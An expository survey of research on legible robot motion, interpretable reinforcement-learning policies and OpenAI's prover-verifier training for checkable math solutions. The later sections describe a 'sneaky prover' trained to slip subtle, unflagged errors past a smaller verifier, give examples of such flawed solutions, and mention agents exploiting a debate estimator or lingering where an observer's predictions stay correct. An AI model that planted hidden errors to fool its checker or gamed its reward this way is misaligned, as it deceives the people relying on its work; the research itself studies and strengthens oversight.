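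Without a constraint, the program can keep exaggerating the path indefinitely. In the researchers' example, pushing the path further out always raises the legibility score. The formula compares only the listed goals, so it doesn't account for an observer who decides that the robot is broken or has a goal that isn't listed. The researchers therefore cap how inefficient the path can be. When the path reaches the cap, each adjustment follows the slope of legibility minus a multiple of inefficiency, so the cap works like a penalty on inefficiency.

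In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested the cap on path cost with participants who had no robotics experience. Below a certain cost, exaggerating the motion more made the robot's goal clearer to participants. Above it, participants found the motion confusing and became less confident about the goal, even though the legibility score kept rising. A robot trained on the score alone would then become both less efficient and harder to understand.

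Another experiment tested whether legible and predictable motion differ for real observers. Its 432 participants watched videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some participants imagined the motion first and then rated how well the video matched it. On average, they rated the efficient path 0.8 points higher than the legible one on a seven-point scale, which is a small effect. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earlier correct guesses scored higher. They averaged 6.75 with the legible path and 5.73 with the efficient one, compared with 2.5 for random guessing.

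HERB was an exception, because participants found its legible path at least as predictable as its efficient one. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, each described a different motion. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula assumes that everyone expects the shortest path, which was not true for HERB, so it failed to identify the more predictable path.

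### Legibility as a reward

These motion planners optimise a whole path at once. To train an agent that acts step by step, a designer needs a score for individual actions. The usual framework is a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the actions, the chance of each outcome and the rewards. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and acts optimally afterwards.

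A policy-legible Markov decision process uses Q-values to measure how strongly an action points to one goal among several. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward for an agent pursuing goal n as

e^(βQₙ(s,a)) ÷ Σ e^(βQₘ(s,a))

where the sum runs over all the goals m, Qₘ is the Q-value for an agent pursuing goal m, and β sets how sharply the observer distinguishes good actions from slightly worse ones. The reward is the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal after seeing this one action, if all the goals were equally likely beforehand.

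Suppose an agent wants a gold apple and there is one other apple nearby. A step forward has a Q-value of 10 for either apple, so it earns a legible reward of 0.5. A step to the side has a Q-value of 9 for the gold apple and 7 for the other, so with β at 1 it earns 0.88. The side step is more informative because it is slightly worse than the forward step for getting the gold apple but much worse for getting the other one. In this design, the legible reward replaces the task reward, and the task affects training only through the Q-values.

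Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, keep both. They take an agent that has already learned its task and change only how it picks actions. Each action's new value is

Q(s,a) + λ log P(policy | s,a)

where P is the probability that an observer would assign to the agent's actual policy after seeing the action. An action that no other policy would choose has a probability near 1 and loses almost nothing. An ambiguous action loses value in proportion to λ.

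In the main test, an agent travelled along a tunnel containing patches of four colours. It earned a point for each cell of its own colour and lost 10 if it hit an obstacle, which also ended the run. The observer, a simulation that used the agent's own neural network, had to infer which colour the agent was collecting.

| λ | Share of possible reward collected | Tunnels completed | Average probability given to the true policy |
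|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 95% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 87% | 0.51 |

The agent became more legible by keeping away from the other colours, which had previously been harmless to cross. Most of the gain came from raising λ from 0 to 1, which increased the observer's average probability by 0.18 and lowered the share of tunnels completed by 4 percentage points. Raising λ from 1 to 5 increased the probability by only 0.03 and lowered the share completed by another 8 points.

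Persiani and Hellström conclude that the loss is noticeable only at high values of λ. That is true of the reward collected, but the agent crashed in 5% of tunnels at the smallest weight they tried, up from 1%. The formula suggests why large weights do damage. An action that is equally likely under all four policies has a probability of 1/4, whose logarithm is about −1.4. At λ = 5, such an action loses the agent about 7 points, as much as it earns from seven cells of its own colour. In some of their examples, the agent avoided the wrong colour so strongly that it never crossed its own, even with no obstacles in the way.

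### When the observer is a teammate

In a team, unlike in the tunnel, other agents can use the information that an agent gives up reward to provide. Liu and colleagues describe a leader and a follower who must meet at one of several exits, but only the leader knows which one. If the leader takes the shortest route, its first five moves fit two exits equally well, so the follower trails behind and has to make a detour. Together they need 18 moves. If the leader takes a longer route that reveals the exit early, the follower can take a shortcut and the total falls to 16. To train leaders to do this, Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward at each step for the gap between the follower's estimated belief and the true goal.

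Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, measured the effect in two simulated games. A leader was given the order in which the team had to reach its targets, and a follower had to infer that order from the leader's actions. The leader was trained on the ordinary task reward in some runs and on the policy-legible reward in others. The follower always used an ordinary policy.

In the first game, the pair had to collect six food items, each of which they could only pick up together. The researchers ran 250 simulations for each type of leader on each of seven grid sizes. The two teams took almost the same number of steps on the 5×5 grid (38 against 39) and the 8×8 grid (54 against 55). On the other five grids, the team with the legible leader was significantly faster. The follower identified each item sooner with a legible leader, by about half a step to one step on grids up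 to 8×8 and by about 8 to 17 steps on the three larger grids.

In the second game, two hunters had to catch seven fleeing prey, and each capture required both hunters.

| Grid | Steps with an ordinary leader | Steps with a legible leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | about 113 | about 90 |
| 15×15 | about 135 | about 135 |
| 20×20 | about 315 | about 315 |

On the 15×15 grid, the follower still identified the target sooner, but the team caught the prey no faster. On the largest grid, the follower no longer identified the target sooner either. Faria and colleagues suggest that prey with more room can escape or bunch together while the leader signals. Food stays where it is, so a detour only adds steps. The researchers propose that a leader could signal while the prey are spread out and switch to the direct approach when groups begin to form.

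The experiments measured steps for the whole team, so they do not show how much the leader gave up. The follower was a program that inferred goals by Bayesian reasoning, as the legible reward assumes an observer does. A person might notice less or misread the detour. Still, these results change how we should measure what an agent gives up to be legible. A detour is a loss if the task reward covers only the leader's route, but if the reward covers the whole team's time, the detour can be part of the best policy, and an agent could learn it without a separate bonus.

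### When two bonuses conflict

A designer who wants understandable behaviour might reward both explicability and action legibility. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, show that the two can affect the same agent differently. In observer-aware planning, the agent keeps an estimate of what the observer believes, and its reward depends on that estimate. The same planner can produce legible, explicable or predictable behaviour, depending on the reward.

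The agent crosses a maze with three possible goals, and the observer can see it only in one row of cells and at the goals. The legibility reward penalises the agent according to how far the observer's belief is from certainty about the true goal. The explicability reward penalises it according to the probability the observer assigns to the agent moving at random. In both cases shown here, the true goal is the left one.

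With the legibility reward, the agent enters the visible row at its left end and returns to that cell several times before going to the goal, because each sighting there strengthens the observer's belief in the left-hand goal. With the explicability reward, it goes directly to a visible cell that is on the way to all three goals, so the observer can tell that the agent is heading somewhere, but not where. The legible agent's repeated visits would presumably look more like wandering.

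The researchers also measured what each behaviour cost. Every move costs 0.01, and less negative values are better.

| Reward | Task return of the optimal route | Task return of the observer-aware route |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left-hand goal | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Explicability, left-hand goal | −0.13 | −0.13 |

The legible agent made roughly two extra moves to reach the left-hand goal and at least seven to reach the middle one. The explicable agent lost nothing measurable, probably because the open maze offers many equally short routes and the agent could choose the one that looked most purposeful.

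Some of these rewards also gave the agent little reason to finish. Once the observer was nearly certain of the left-hand goal, the legibility penalty became so small that the agent lost almost no reward by delaying, and Lepers and colleagues had to add a separate penalty for each move. A reward for predictable actions caused a worse failure in another maze. The agent found a hidden corridor where the observer kept correctly predicting that it would move down, and it stayed there instead of going to its goal. Adding the same penalty for each move fixed this.

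The two bonuses conflict because they address different gaps in the observer's knowledge. Rewarding explicability makes the agent less efficient when the observer has the wrong model of the task, as in the taxi experiment, and correcting the model removes this loss. Even if the observer's model is perfect, an efficient action can fit several goals, and the agent then loses efficiency by making its actions legible. For example, a robot may take a detour to show which of two neighbouring cups it is reaching for. A better model of the task would not help the observer identify the cup, but the robot could avoid the detour by announcing its choice.

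If the observer's model is correct and the observer expects efficient behaviour, a bonus for expected actions favours the same action as the task reward, and both oppose the legibility bonus. In the two-cup example, suppose the task reward subtracts 1 point per unit of travel, and the designer adds a legibility bonus of w times the probability the observer assigns to the right-hand cup at the early point in the path. Swinging out raises that probability by 0.16 and adds 0.64 units of travel, so the robot swings out when w is above about 4.

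At w = 6, the robot takes the legible path. If the designer also wants predictable motion and subtracts another point for each unit of travel beyond the expected path, the switching weight doubles to about 8. With w still at 6, the robot goes back to reaching straight for the cup. It avoids the new penalty entirely, but the observer is again only 57% sure which cup it is reaching for.

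## How much performance is lost when the whole policy must be readable?

Researchers in interpretable reinforcement learning try to make the whole policy readable, whereas a robot that swings its hand wide to show which cup it is reaching for makes only that one movement easier to understand.

Studies of readable policies mostly use decision trees, linear policies and short programs. The nodes of a decision tree are its questions and its leaves, which are the actions at the ends of its branches. A linear policy multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results to score each action, and picks the action with the highest score. A program can combine such rules with "if" statements and earlier measurements.

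A policy in one of these forms can still be too long to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the rules that led a large tree to an action, but a person cannot do the tree's calculations by hand.

### Limiting the policy or penalising its length

A designer can set a hard limit, such as 500 nodes, which rules out any behaviour that needs more, however much reward it would earn. Alternatively, the designer can subtract a small penalty for every node, which amounts to an explanation bonus for short policies. Longer policies stay available, but their extra task reward must at least equal the extra penalty.

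In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees to play the video game Pong, in which scores run from −21 to 21. The smallest tree that scored 0 had 31 nodes, the smallest that scored 20 had 127, and the smallest with a perfect 21 had 769.

With a limit of 500 nodes, the best of these three trees is the one with 127. A penalty of 0.01 points per node leads to the same choice, because the 769-node tree scores only one point more, and its 642 extra nodes add 6.42 points of penalty. If the designer makes every point in the game worth ten times as much, the gain becomes 10 points, which exceeds the added penalty. The penalised agent then switches to the 769-node tree, while the agent with the 500-node limit still chooses the 127-node tree.

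Hard limits on complexity are common. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) caps its scheduling programs at a depth of four, because deeper programs can perform better but are harder to read. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) instead penalises the weights inside a tree that plans bridge maintenance. A penalty strength of 0.1 made the results drastically worse, but a tree trained with a milder penalty and then pruned to one question and two leaves performed about as well as a neural network. Since such a simple rule was good enough, the strong penalty probably hurt performance by disrupting training.

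### Copying a neural network into a tree

Reinforcement learning improves a neural network through many small adjustments. A decision tree is harder to train this way, because changing one question near the top can change the path of every situation that reaches it. Researchers therefore often train a network first and then fit a tree that imitates it, which is called policy distillation.

Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

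1. Train a neural network on the task reward. This network is the expert.
2. Run the expert and record what it does in each situation.
3. Fit a tree to these examples.
4. Run the tree, and record what the expert would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
5. Add these examples to the collection and fit a new tree, drawing more often on situations where a wrong action would be costly.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times and keep the tree that performs best.

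Step 4 is necessary because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in situations the expert never visits. In step 5, the weight on a situation is the expert's expected reward minus the expected reward after the worst available action. In Pong, the weight is large when the ball is about to pass the paddle and small when it is far away.

Bastani and colleagues show why the weighting matters with an example of an agent in a corridor. The expert walks left and turns through a door just before the end to collect the largest reward. A policy that always goes left matches the expert everywhere except at the door, where it walks past and gets no reward. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the expert at nearly every step but finds a reward almost as large at the other end. An algorithm that only counts matching actions would choose the always-left policy over the always-right one.

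VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score at Pong, compared with 7,967 for the same method without the weighting. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, which is 4% below the network's 4,189. Nobody could read a tree that large, but software can check it, which was the researchers' main aim.

In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree achieved the maximum score in tests. Using verification software, the researchers then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. They fixed the tree by adding one node at the top.

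### Programs that drive a racing car

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, distilled neural networks into programs that drive a simulated racing car. The designer supplies a "sketch", a grammar that defines which programs are allowed. Here, each program switches between simple controllers according to the sensor readings. The algorithm tries short program templates and tunes their numbers to imitate a neural driver. It then races the best program, records what the network would have done in the same situations, and searches similar programs for a closer match. It repeats this until the reward stops improving.

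The programs were slower than the networks, by 13% on an easy track and 45% on a harder one. They also steered much more smoothly on the easy track, where the standard deviation of the steering actions was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. The networks crashed on all four unfamiliar tracks the researchers tried, and the programs finished them.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs coped with new tracks only because they drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with half the original reward for forward speed.

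| Driver | Lap on easy track | Lap on harder track | Unfamiliar tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0:54 | 1:50 | Crashed on all four |
| Program | 1:02 | 2:39 | Finished all four |
| Network with cautious reward | 1:17 | 2:24 | 69% to 100% finished, depending on the track |

The percentages cover only the networks that had learned to complete their training track, 13 of 30 on the easy track and 4 of 15 on the harder one. A network can also cope with new tracks if its reward encourages caution. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would crash too if the search were better at finding fast programs.

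The search included a small preference for readability. When two programs' lap times were within a second of each other, Verma and colleagues kept the one with fewer "if" statements. This tie-break can explain little of the gap between programs and networks, which was 7 seconds on the easy track and 49 on the harder one.

### Comparing readable policies across tasks

In a much larger comparison, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled expert networks into about 40,000 smaller policies for 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. The Atari policies received object positions instead of raw images. The smaller policies were linear rules, ordinary decision trees, trees whose questions combine several measurements, and small neural networks. The trees had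 4 to 128 nodes, and the largest networks had two layers of 16 units.

To compare such different forms, the researchers rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each operation spelled out. They used the time the program took to choose an action as a stand-in for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and its size in bytes for the effort of reading all of it. A tree can be long but quick, because each decision follows only one branch. Trees therefore looked more readable than networks when measured by time, but small networks could look more readable when measured by size.

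No form of policy was best in every environment. A tree gave the best trade-off between score and readability in Pong, while a small neural network did so in LunarLander, where the agent lands a simulated spacecraft. Only the simpler policies solved Pong, whereas simplifying the policy in LunarLander lowered the score only once the policy became very simple. None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 measurements to Pong's 20. On average, the distilled policies nearly always matched their experts on classic control but fell short on the robots and Atari games.

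These measures are quick to calculate, but how long a computer takes to run a policy is only a rough guide to how well a person can understand it. The size limits also matter, because Kohler and colleagues did not test whether a larger tree could solve Seaquest.

Two studies from 2026 also found that the loss depends on the task. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves:

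| Task | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (a walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree lost 44% of the expert's performance on HalfCheetah, compared with 4% for VIPER's much larger tree. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the expert in the newer study scored more than twice as high and so left more room for a drop. In LunarLander the tree outscored its expert, perhaps because the expert network had overfitted.

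Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees step by step. On most tasks the score changed little at first and then dropped sharply, but smaller trees did not always score lower. In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 237, one with 116 leaves scored 138, and one with 32 leaves scored 206. Scores at each size varied widely, so part of the dip at 116 leaves may be noise.

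*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) also found that trees performed well on Atari games but not always on LunarLander. In the game RoadRunner, trees kept at least 99% of the expert's score. For one LunarLander expert, as in the corridor, the policy that copied more actions did worse. A tree chose the same action as the expert in 78% of situations but kept only 46% of the score. Logistic regression, a linear policy that assigns probabilities to actions, agreed with the expert in 73% of situations and scored almost twice as much as the expert.

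### A bound on the gap

Disagreement with the expert matters most when it greatly reduces performance. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, use this idea to limit how far a readable policy's performance can fall below the expert's. They start from the expert's advantage function, which measures how much better or worse it is to take a given action once and then follow the expert than to follow the expert throughout.

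If we add up the advantages of the readable policy's actions over the situations that policy visits, we get the exact gap in total reward. But the designer may only have recordings of the expert. Adapting an earlier result, Dispoto and colleagues use the expert's situations and subtract an allowance for the difference:

readable policy's reward − expert's reward ≥ A − γD² ÷ (2(1 − γ)³)

Here A is the discounted total of the advantages over the expert's situations, and is usually negative. D is the largest difference between the two policies in any situation, found by adding up the differences in their probabilities for each action. γ is the discount factor. The formula assumes that the reward for one step is at most 1.

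D is squared because a larger difference between the policies takes the readable policy to more unfamiliar situations and can also make each of its choices there worse. The allowance also grows quickly as γ approaches 1, because early mistakes then have more time to affect later rewards.

For example, at γ = 0.9 an agent can earn at most 10. If D is 0.02, the allowance is 0.18. If D is 0.1, it rises to 4.5. But if a tree always picks a different action from a deterministic expert in even one situation, D is 2 and the allowance is 1,800, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore more useful for guiding training than for estimating the loss. It implies that the tree should imitate the expert closely overall, and most closely where mistakes lose the most reward.

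The researchers trained linear policies this way. In a pendulum task with 100 possible actions, including the advantages gave higher and steadier scores than imitation alone. In a simulated market without transaction costs, the method reduced a complex trading agent to a rule that buys when the best bid is for more units than the best offer and sells when it is for fewer.

### Why a lower score need not mean a preference for readable actions

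Nothing in this bound depends on whether an action is easy to explain. A readable policy can lose reward just because it copies the expert badly. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that distilled trees perform poorly whenever a tree is a poor approximation of the expert. We can split the loss into two parts:

expert − distilled tree = (expert − best tree of that size) + (best tree of that size − distilled tree)

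The first bracketed term is the loss from the size limit, and the second is the loss from imperfect distillation. To separate them, researchers can train a tree of the same size directly on the task reward. Suppose the network scores 100, the distilled tree 70 and the directly trained tree 90. The best tree of that size then scores at least 90, so the size limit accounts for at most 10 of the 30 lost points and distillation for at least 20.

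Existing work suggests that distilling a trained policy into a tree often accounts for part of the loss. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that the trees VIPER distills do not give the best performance for their size. Marton, Grams and colleagues developed SYMPOL, which trains trees directly on reward (*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, 2024). SYMPOL chooses actions with an ordinary tree but treats its yes-or-no splits as smooth when calculating how to adjust them. Its trees averaged about 50 nodes and performed comparably to neural networks in most test environments. On a pendulum task, other methods lost much of their performance when they converted the trained policy into a tree, a step SYMPOL does not need.

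A performance loss caused by limiting the tree's size is not evidence that the agent prefers explainable actions. HalfCheetah has six joints to control, and a tree that assigns one fixed combination of joint torques to each leaf can produce only as many combinations as it has leaves. Its movements will be cruder than a network's, whether or not an observer finds them easier to understand.

To test for a preference, a researcher could use a tree large enough to represent both the efficient behaviour and a simpler one, and vary only the weight on the explanation bonus. If the tree switches to the simpler behaviour as the weight rises, and switches back when the bonus is removed, the bonus caused the switch. The researcher should also compare the policies' actions in the same situations and calculate how much each disagreement reduces performance. Copying errors should not consistently tend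 towards actions that are easier to explain.

Some methods favor actions that a simple program can express. In one described by Rajabpour and colleagues, a teacher searches for action sequences that earn a high reward and stay close to what the program currently does. The program then learns from those sequences, so the teacher may give up a better sequence that the program cannot express. In their tests on leaving a parking space, programs trained this way succeeded from 26% of the training positions, compared with 86% for neural networks. In tighter spaces, the rates were 16% for programs and 18% for networks. But the networks used a different learning algorithm, so we cannot tell how much of the gap came from the teacher's preference for simple sequences.

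### Must readability reduce performance?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. Rudin also points to a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, that was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that predicts whether people will be arrested again.

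These examples involve single predictions, but an agent makes many decisions in a row, and each mistake can lead to a situation it handles even worse. Still, readable policies for CartPole and Pong lose little or no performance. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove that a small tree can represent an optimal policy for any maze in the class they study. For a fixed number of dimensions, the tree's depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of obstacles. However, each question in the tree can combine several coordinates, and Kohler and colleagues object that the proof does not show that people can understand such trees.

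The best evidence that readable policies perform worse comes from the walking and running robots and from Seaquest. But it shows only that researchers have not found small policies that do well, and much of it relies on CART, a 1984 method for fitting trees. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare CART with a modern neural network. SYMPOL's results support this objection, since better training recovered performance that earlier tree methods had lost.

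The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports Rudin's proposal that nobody should use an uninterpretable model for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Few developers could prove this, because they would have to rule out every short program and small tree. A designer choosing a policy now can only compare the best ones that current methods find.

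Rudin's argument also depends on having meaningful measurements, which some of the best results for readable policies on Atari games don't use. Qian and colleagues use a neural network to compress each image into 16 numbers, and their tree branches on conditions such as whether the thirteenth number is above 0.81. A person can follow every branch without knowing what the number means. The tree's high score therefore does not show that a fully readable policy could do as well, because the tree still relies on a neural network to process the images.

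## What did prover-verifier training find about the cost of checkable answers?

A language model is much too large to rewrite as a readable tree, but a reader may still be able to check its individual answers. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much accuracy a model loses when its reward also depends on whether a weaker model can check its work. They used grade-school math word problems because a program can compare each final answer with the known one. They call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax", an idea they credit to a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, a member of the team.

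### Training for correct answers alone

For comparison, the team first trained a model on the task reward alone, and it reached high accuracy. Its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct.

The team then asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each solution. Half the solutions were correct, and participants had to judge the whole solution, not just its final answer. They could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones when the model had not yet had this training. With the trained model they were slower and made more mistakes, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where a check is most useful.

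The time limit makes long solutions look worse than they might to a reader with more time, so part of the decline may be due to length. The test also left out about a third of the problems because a model's 128 attempts at them were all correct or all incorrect. Its 15,983 judgements therefore cover only problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others.

A weaker form of the same pattern appears outside grade-school mathematics. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening portions of reasoning written by 12 larger ones and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission tests. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less (correlation −0.39).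 The most accurate model ranked 11th of the 12 for how much its reasoning helped, though the third most accurate ranked first. The larger models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the correlation cannot show that training for correctness made their reasoning harder to use.

### A game with three roles

To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a training game with three roles:

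- The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
- The sneaky prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
- The verifier, a much smaller model, earns reward for scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones.

The two provers are the same language model with different instructions. The instructions for the sneaky role are to add a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out.

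The game is designed to achieve checkability, which requires completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts its solutions. Soundness means that no prover of the same class can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. Neural networks will not meet either condition perfectly, so the team looked for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that usually accepts its correct solutions and rarely accepts an adversary's wrong ones.

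Kim and Lee object that this version of completeness mixes accuracy with checkability, since a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable solutions to the ones it gets right. They therefore define completeness only for correct solutions and treat accuracy separately. This makes the legibility tax easier to state, because a prover can then be fully checkable and still inaccurate.

Kirchner and colleagues also prove a theorem about equilibria in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring, anticipating that each prover will then respond with whatever earns it the most. If an incorrect solution could score above zero, the sneaky prover would submit it and the verifier would lose reward, so the best verifier gives no incorrect solution a score above zero. The theorem states that such an equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness can both hold. Since their completeness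 requires a correct answer to every problem, the legibility tax at this equilibrium is zero.

The proof assumes that a prover can write any solution to any problem, but real models cannot, and their training moves in small steps that may never reach an equilibrium. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) gives an example from a related game. A prover splits a claim about a story into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim on which the estimator seems most mistaken, repeating this process until a stronger model checks a simple claim. In theory this favours honest provers, but in training the agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Larger models may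 do better, since these had only about a billion parameters and the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability before training.

### How the rounds work

Kirchner and colleagues divided their problems into two halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover. Each round then had these steps:

1. Collect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
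2. Train a new verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that it learns to give the correct one a higher score.
3. Freeze the verifier and train the prover with reinforcement learning, assigning it the helpful or the sneaky role at random.
4. Stop when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and add the new solutions to the collection.

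Both models go back to their original weights at the start of each round. Only the verifier's training examples carry over, so each new verifier learns from the tricks that fooled earlier ones.

The tricks became harder to spot as training went on. In one early sneaky solution, the task was to work out how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after 60% had been sold, but the text rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. In a later one, two flatmates had to split the price of paint for 1,150 square feet of wall, where a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The only error was giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the number of gallons needed from three to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

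The verifiers became harder to fool as well. The team tested them against new sneaky provers that shared no weights with a helpful one. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. These attacks cover only a few of the ways to deceive a verifier, so the results are evidence that soundness improved, but not proof.

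### How much accuracy the prover lost

Kim and Lee summarise the result as roughly 60% accuracy for the prover trained to give checkable answers and 80% for the one trained for correctness alone, so the checkable prover gave about twice as many wrong answers. Its accuracy had risen from round to round, partly closing the gap.

Training made the helpful prover considerably more accurate at mathematics than the starting model without making its solutions harder for people to check. Under the same 45-second limit, participants judged the final helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's. The loss in accuracy appears only when the helpful prover is compared with the prover trained for correctness.

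Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people. They also report that people found sneaky solutions from later training rounds harder to catch, but the evidence is from a flawed pilot study. Its 10 participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could also explain the result. Small models are also an imperfect stand-in for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between the two in its title.

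### The size of the verifier

The team measured the verifier's size as its pretraining compute relative to the prover's. Training was similar at ratios between about 1/1,000 and 1/63. At 1/10,000, it became unstable and produced provers that were both inaccurate and hard to follow. In one sample from this setting, the question asked for the age of Shawna's father, who is 45. The prover's answer contained repeated promises to introduce "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars.

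A verifier as large as the prover gave the opposite result, with high accuracy but poor legibility. It also did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed the problems at both extremes.

A designer therefore cannot get clear answers without losing accuracy just by using a better verifier. With the large verifier, the prover stayed accurate but was under little pressure to write clearly. The experiments do not include a verifier between 1/63 of the prover's size and its full size, where a better compromise might lie.

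### What each reward favours

The team tried three rewards for the prover. The best for legibility was signed relative convincingness, which starts from the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch of solutions to the same problem. For the helpful prover, it works as follows:

- A correct solution with an above-average score earns the difference.
- An incorrect solution with an above-average score loses the difference.
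- Any other solution earns −1, whether or not it is correct.

The correctness-gated reward is the success-only bonus from earlier, with its fixed −2 for incorrect solutions. The third reward is the verifier's score alone, which the team called "Goodharting" after the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it. If the average score in a batch is zero, the helpful prover receives:

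| Solution | Signed relative reward | Correctness-gated reward | Verifier score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, scores 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correct, scores −0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Incorrect, scores 0.3 | −0.3 | −2 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect, scores −0.3 | −1 | −2 | −0.3 |

Under the signed relative reward, a convincing wrong answer can earn more than an unconvincing right one (−0.3 compared with −1 in this example). This happens whenever the wrong answer scores less than 1 above the average. A correct and convincing solution still earns the most, so the problem arises only when the prover cannot find one.

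Repeated verifier training works against this preference. Once a convincing wrong solution enters the collection, the next verifier learns to score it lower. When the solution's score falls below the average, it receives −1, the same as an unconvincing correct solution, so the prover still has no reason to choose the correct one.

The team kept the signed relative reward because it trained the verifier better. The correctness-gated reward lets the sneaky prover focus on producing wrong solutions, and the two provers quickly developed styles so different that a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can then score solutions by their style and learn little about mathematics. Under the signed relative reward, the sneaky prover also loses 1 for an unconvincing wrong solution, so it has to keep writing like the helpful one. By the last round, the small model did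 little better than chance at telling which prover had written a solution.

The signed relative reward gives the verifier harder examples to learn from, but it weakens the helpful prover's incentive to be correct. The 60% accuracy came from training with this reward. Training with the correctness-gated reward went worse, so Kirchner and colleagues did not test it on people. They may not have found the best settings for it.

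### Where the lost accuracy could come from

The signed relative reward is one likely cause of the tax, but the experiment changed several other things at once.

The helpful prover shared its weights with the sneaky one, so training the sneaky role to give wrong answers could make the helpful role worse at mathematics. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and the researchers suggest shared weights as a possible reason. The sneaky role also took up half of the training samples. A prover trained only for correctness had neither disadvantage. Training the helpful and sneaky provers as separate models would show how much of the accuracy gap between the helpful prover and the correctness-only prover comes from sharing a model.

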